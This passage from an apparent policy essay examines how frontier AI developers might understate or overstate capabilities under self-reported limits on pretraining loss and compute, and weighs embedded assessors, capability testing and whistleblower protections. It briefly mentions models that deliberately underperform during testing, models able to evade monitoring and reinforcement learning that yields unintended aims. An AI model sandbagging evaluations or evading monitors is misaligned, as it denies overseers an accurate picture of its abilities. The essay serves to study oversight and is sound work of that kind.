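| Fryer's two tracks | Yes, at least roughly | Yes with an accurate auditor; no under liability | Yes, on the liability track | Only if audit findings do not bring costly new duties |
| Evidence-based licences | Yes | Yes, if test results predict behaviour in use | No, it risks only its fee | Yes for a fixed requirement; untested if results change it |
| Auction | It must know its costs and the value of the rewards | Yes, if the regulator can measure compliance | No | Yes if the minimum ignores past results |
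| Staged testing | No | Partly, but the trial can itself do harm | No | Shown for one product over two periods |
| Regulatory markets | No | It depends on the private regulator's tests | No, but the private regulator can lose its licence | It depends on continued government oversight |
| Vigilant payments | No | Yes, if the government monitors independently | No, but the private regulator can lose its payment | Partly, since standards rise and fall |

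None of these proposals solves the ratchet effect. Guerreiro and colleagues come closest, because their regulator makes no promises and is free to act on everything it learns. But they describe their central problem as learning about uncertain risks rather than extracting what a developer already knows. Their result would not hold if a developer could influence the trial and privately knew that its model was dangerous.

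Singh and colleagues let evidence build up over time, and Bornstein and colleagues allow repeated submissions, but neither model includes a regulator that tightens the requirement because developers did well. Fryer's tracks would face this ratchet problem as soon as auditors began to report. The licensing system that Hadfield and Clark propose would face it too, because its experts would revise the standard as they learned what models could do. The model by Bova and colleagues has the reverse of a ratchet, because good behaviour leads to weaker scrutiny.

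A regulator could add a commitment to several of these designs. In the auction example, it could announce rising minimum levels for several years ahead and keep to them whatever developers achieved. Developers would then have no reason to cut their extra spending by two thirds. But the commitment would be hard to keep if models became dangerous faster than expected.

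## Outside measurement, shared limits and protected reporting

Payment rules and licences need a regulator with legal powers that few governments have. AI companies have begun trying simpler arrangements. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published internal measurements, discussed limits that every leading developer might accept, and agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Governments could also legally protect companies and employees that report problems.

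### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage worked. It is the average of −ln p over a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50%.

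On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's main models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

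Pachocki expected powerful new abilities to appear once loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know which ones. He proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would agree in advance on a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

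Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index which combines many tests into a single scale. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists his examples.

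| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. OpenAI's longer series has the same gap. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came after pretraining.

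Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a company could, with almost no effort, change its training methods so that the loss figure got worse while the model stayed just as able. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that companies could also use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods, so progress might jump when the pause ended.

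These objections apply to using loss as the only measure, which Pachocki had not proposed. Loss has stayed informative even as models keep outgrowing ordinary tests, and a company can measure it before the second stage of training begins. Kaplan would use it alongside three other measures: the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

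### How a self-measured limit could create a ratchet

Each company currently calculates loss with its own software and text, so outsiders can compare trends but not levels. One reason, given by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that Anthropic's software divides text into many more tokens than OpenAI's does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but one company divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 120. If the first model's loss per token is 0.84, the second's is 0.70. At OpenAI's recent pace, that difference equals almost eleven months of progress. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, and OpenAI staff replied that this would not be hard to do.

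Deliberate distortion is a more serious problem. Suppose developers agree to pause when a model's loss reaches 0.70, and one of them trains a model with a loss of 0.69. It could avoid the pause by reporting 0.71. In the two-period ratchet models, an able firm that wants to look weak has to produce less, which reduces its profit. This developer would lose almost nothing, because it could report a worse loss and still sell the model's full ability. A regulator could discourage hiding by rewarding a low reported loss, but that would also reward companies for approaching the limit.

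The ratchet appears when companies or regulators use today's reports to set the next limit, and Pachocki wants a series of limits. If a rapid fall in loss leads to a stricter limit, every developer has a reason to report slower progress. Other ways of setting the limit reverse the incentive. Suppose developers agree that nobody may go more than 0.05 below the loss of the best existing model. If that model's true loss is 0.75, the limit should be 0.70. If the leader reports 0.73 instead, the limit becomes 0.68, which gives the leader about seven more weeks of progress at the recent pace. The leader would then have a reason to overstate its progress before the agreement and understate it afterwards.

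The condition for lifting a limit also gives companies a reason to exaggerate. A company waiting to resume training gains if others believe that monitoring has reached the agreed milestone, and it would probably know better than anyone else whether its own monitoring works.

An outside assessor could make hiding capabilities harder by measuring loss on recent private text that the company had not seen. The assessor would have to confirm that the company tested the same model it went on to develop. A company could still deliberately train a model to predict badly. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to raise loss with little harm to useful abilities. Davidmanheim agreed that this was possible with a known set of text, but thought most other plausible measures were easier to game.

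One advantage of test scores for finished models over loss is that customers care about them, so a developer that deliberately scored badly might lose sales. This deterrent does not apply to models that only staff use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models, and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic volunteered that information, and no customer would have noticed if it had left the model out.

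### Rules for counting computing power

Governments already use another self-reported number, the computing power used in training. Auditors can inspect records of chips and electricity, but computing power is becoming a poorer guide to ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in early 2025 that laws based on the scale of pretraining could miss progress from other methods. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. California's law sets its threshold at that number. One model above the threshold is enough to bring a company under the law, but the duty to publish test results for each new model may not cover a very capable model below it.

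A threshold also gives companies a reason to count narrowly. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) use the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model used in training V3. Casper and colleagues propose counting everything a developer spends on a project, including failed versions and the training of such "teacher" models. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to file itemised reports that an auditor could check.

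They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that safety research does not push a company over the threshold. But an exemption gives companies a reason to relabel other research as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, instead count doubtful cases as capabilities work. That closes the loophole, but some genuine safety research would then use up part of a company's allowance.

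*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to avoid judging each project's purpose. Companies would have to use perhaps 25% of their computing power for work whose code and results they published, with few exceptions. Another 70% would go to serving customers. A company would have little reason to do its most valuable capabilities research in the published share, since rivals could copy it.

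Their plan could still create a ratchet. The government would measure how capable models were and adjust these minimum shares. If high scores led it to raise the customers' share from 70% to 75%, each company would lose its remaining 5% for private research, so all of them would want their internal models to score lower. Lifland and colleagues also propose letting companies use a model for AI research only about nine months after it finished training. This rule has less of the same problem because it depends on a date, so a developer would gain nothing by hiding the model's ability. But it would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones, and companies could dispute when training had finished.

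*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an auditor might check such limits. A company would log and classify each job that runs on its chips, and publish the totals perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power. If the company had mislabelled 10% of that computing power, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be about 45%, and in either case the auditor would still have to recognise the false label.

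Dean and Larsen think their basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company capped at 20% for capabilities research could be using 26%. They want companies to publish the figures where a false statement carries serious legal liability, such as in financial filings. They also expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully, since few would want to sign a document their own staff knew to be wrong.

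### Assessors inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

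An assessor with this access can ask how hard a team tried to find a dangerous ability, which readers of a system card cannot judge. It can also compare what a company tells the public with what it tells its staff. A developer that expects this comparison has less to gain from reporting selectively.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest example so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

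METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its central estimate was that AECI scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. News coverage left out most of this range. The AP (2026) story, for example, led with development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

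Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The possibility that early figures were too low matters for any rule based on the pace of progress. If a company tests its old models carelessly and its new ones thoroughly, progress will look faster than it was. A company that wanted to look slower could do the reverse.

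Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It explained that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely and had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

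That right improves on an ordinary redaction because readers at least know that something important is missing. In the models of voluntary disclosure, readers can treat silence as bad news when they know that the company has something to report. But here the missing evidence could be good or bad, and METR thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which another evaluator cannot check.

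Competition may explain some of the secrecy. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate, who had no inside information but suspected that the unredacted assessment included Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan published the loss curve a month later, after OpenAI had published its own. If Calvin was right, a rival's disclosure made Anthropic more willing to release what it had withheld. A rule requiring all developers to publish the same measurements on the same day would have a similar effect, since none would reveal its position alone.

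The assessor also faces a version of the ratchet. No state law requires a developer to give METR access, so a very critical report could lead a company to offer less next time. METR staff who want to continue their work might soften their conclusions, even if nobody asks them to. METR's published criticism suggests that this has not happened much. A contract for several years of access that the company could not end over an unwelcome finding would reduce the risk. However, the company would lose some control over who sees its secrets, and a mistake in choosing the assessor would last longer.

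METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows why the wording of a threshold also matters. Brinsa reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as below a factor of 2 when its private central estimate was only just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

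With uncertainty this large, a company can honestly conclude that it is below a threshold by choosing one reasonable estimate over another. A rule could require extra safeguards unless the company showed that the upper end of the range was below 2. Imprecise measurement would then make extra safeguards more likely, which would give the company a reason to measure more precisely. However, some companies would have to add safeguards before they needed them.

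In May, Anthropic (2026) promised to publish more detailed data on how AI tools had sped up its own work and asked which measures could give early warning of AI that improves itself. Regular publication would help outsiders follow the trend, but the company would also learn which of its numbers alarmed officials most.

### When testers fail to find an ability

All of these checks depend on good capability elicitation. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that was near the most METR could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If outside tests stop at 16 hours, a developer that privately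 measures 40 hours can report "at least 16 hours", and the outside result will appear to confirm it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, explain why a negative result is sometimes easier to trust. When testing whether criminals could misuse a model, testers can have advantages that criminals would lack, such as a version without safety training that they can train further on the dangerous task. If they still fail, criminals with ordinary access will probably fail too. Testers have no comparable margin when assessing whether a model could cause harm on its own. They then need to find the model's true limit, and the model might deliberately perform badly.

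The quality of the testing determines how much a negative result should reassure a regulator. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that a model can plan a biological attack. If testers would find that ability nine times out of ten, a negative result lowers the chance to about 6%. If they would find it only three times out of ten, a negative result lowers it to about 32%. A developer that gave its assessors too little time or a weaker version of the model could therefore obtain a negative result that provides little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

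Weak testing can also penalise honest reporting. Under the Soviet bonus formula in the earlier example, a developer that knows its model can score 80 but expects the outside tester to reach only 60 earns $600,000 more by forecasting 60. Any rule that compares a report with an outside test rewards agreement with the tester, even when the tester is wrong.

Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to list the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. A developer would have to explain, for instance, why it believed its testers had found everything the model could do. This would expose half-hearted testing that outsiders could not detect from a score alone. But Barnett and Thiergart would also halt development when the justification was inadequate, which would give developers a strong reason to sound more certain than they were. A regulator could weaken that incentive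 by requiring more testing first and halting development only if the extra tests failed to settle the matter. The model might remain in use during those tests, so the regulator would need the power to restrict it in the meantime.

### Protecting those who report

A legal safe harbour is a promise not to penalise a company that meets certain conditions, such as reporting a flaw promptly. It makes honest reporting less risky for the company, but protection from fines alone will often not outweigh the burden of the new duties that follow a report.

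The state could give companies a grace period before those duties begin. Suppose a company finds a flaw that outsiders would discover 20 weeks later, and the required safeguards cost $1 million a week. Without a grace period, reporting at once costs the company $20 million more in safeguards than waiting. If the fine for concealment is $10 million, a ten-week grace period is enough to make reporting no more expensive than waiting. With a fine of $1 million, California's maximum for a single violation, the grace period would have to last 19 weeks.

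During the grace period, the company would operate a flawed system with the state's permission. But officials would know about the flaw and could warn others, whereas if the company stayed silent, nobody outside it would know. If a company would have reported the flaw anyway, the state would give up some safety for no benefit. An exception for imminent danger seems unavoidable, but a broad one would bring back the commitment problem. To preserve accountability, the protection should exclude false reports and leave injured people free to sue.

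Another approach is to separate the people who collect reports from those who can punish. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before others see the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The separation works as a commitment because the FAA cannot use a report against a pilot if it never learns who filed it.

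This would work less well for AI because there are so few frontier developers that one technical detail may reveal which of them sent a report. The collector would also have to withhold information about some dangers from officials who could order a remedy. California partly separates collecting reports from enforcement, with incident reports going to its Office of Emergency Services while the attorney general brings cases. But officials can share the reports, so a company cannot rely on that separation. A stronger version might let the collector tell officials about the danger immediately but withhold the company's name for a fixed period, unless the company refused to fix the problem.

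A company is less likely to file a false report if any of several employees could expose it without losing their jobs. California's law protects whistleblowers responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer outside those roles who notices a misleading claim may have less protection.

Better detection does little when penalties are low. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 25% to 75%, the expected penalty from a $1 million fine would rise from $250,000 to $750,000. A developer that expected to lose more than $750,000 by reporting truthfully would still have a financial reason to file a false report. Rewards could attract more witnesses, but low fines would limit those too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects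 in large cases. The same share of a $1 million fine would be at most $300,000, which is less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year.

Whistleblowers are also much better at exposing lies than at exposing weak testing, because an employee cannot reveal a result that nobody produced. A company that feared exposure might run fewer tests or tell fewer people about them. Some leaks could also spread dangerous technical details. Letting employees report to officials with the right security clearance would reduce that danger, but the public would then depend on those officials to act.

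The state could also revise thresholds on a fixed schedule, so that developers don't fear that one alarming report will immediately bring stricter rules. Casper and colleagues recommend regular updates, perhaps every three or six months, because the technology changes quickly. But frequent revisions strengthen the ratchet if officials base them on companies' own reports, as Weitzman's formula shows. Companies would be most guarded just before each review.

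Longer intervals encourage candour but let the rules go out of date. At its recent pace, OpenAI's loss would fall by about 0.31 in two years, which is more than the gap of about 0.2 between GPT-4o and the range that Pachocki considers potentially transformative.

Officials could instead announce the changes in advance and tie them to public evidence. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. No single developer's report would affect these steps. But a schedule set in advance would not have accounted for the acceleration of early 2026, and companies could time large training runs to finish just before a stricter threshold applied. If officials kept the power to tighten the rules early, they could promise to use it only after outsiders had confirmed a danger. A company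 could then report a danger with little risk to itself, but officials would have to wait for outside confirmation before tightening the rules early.
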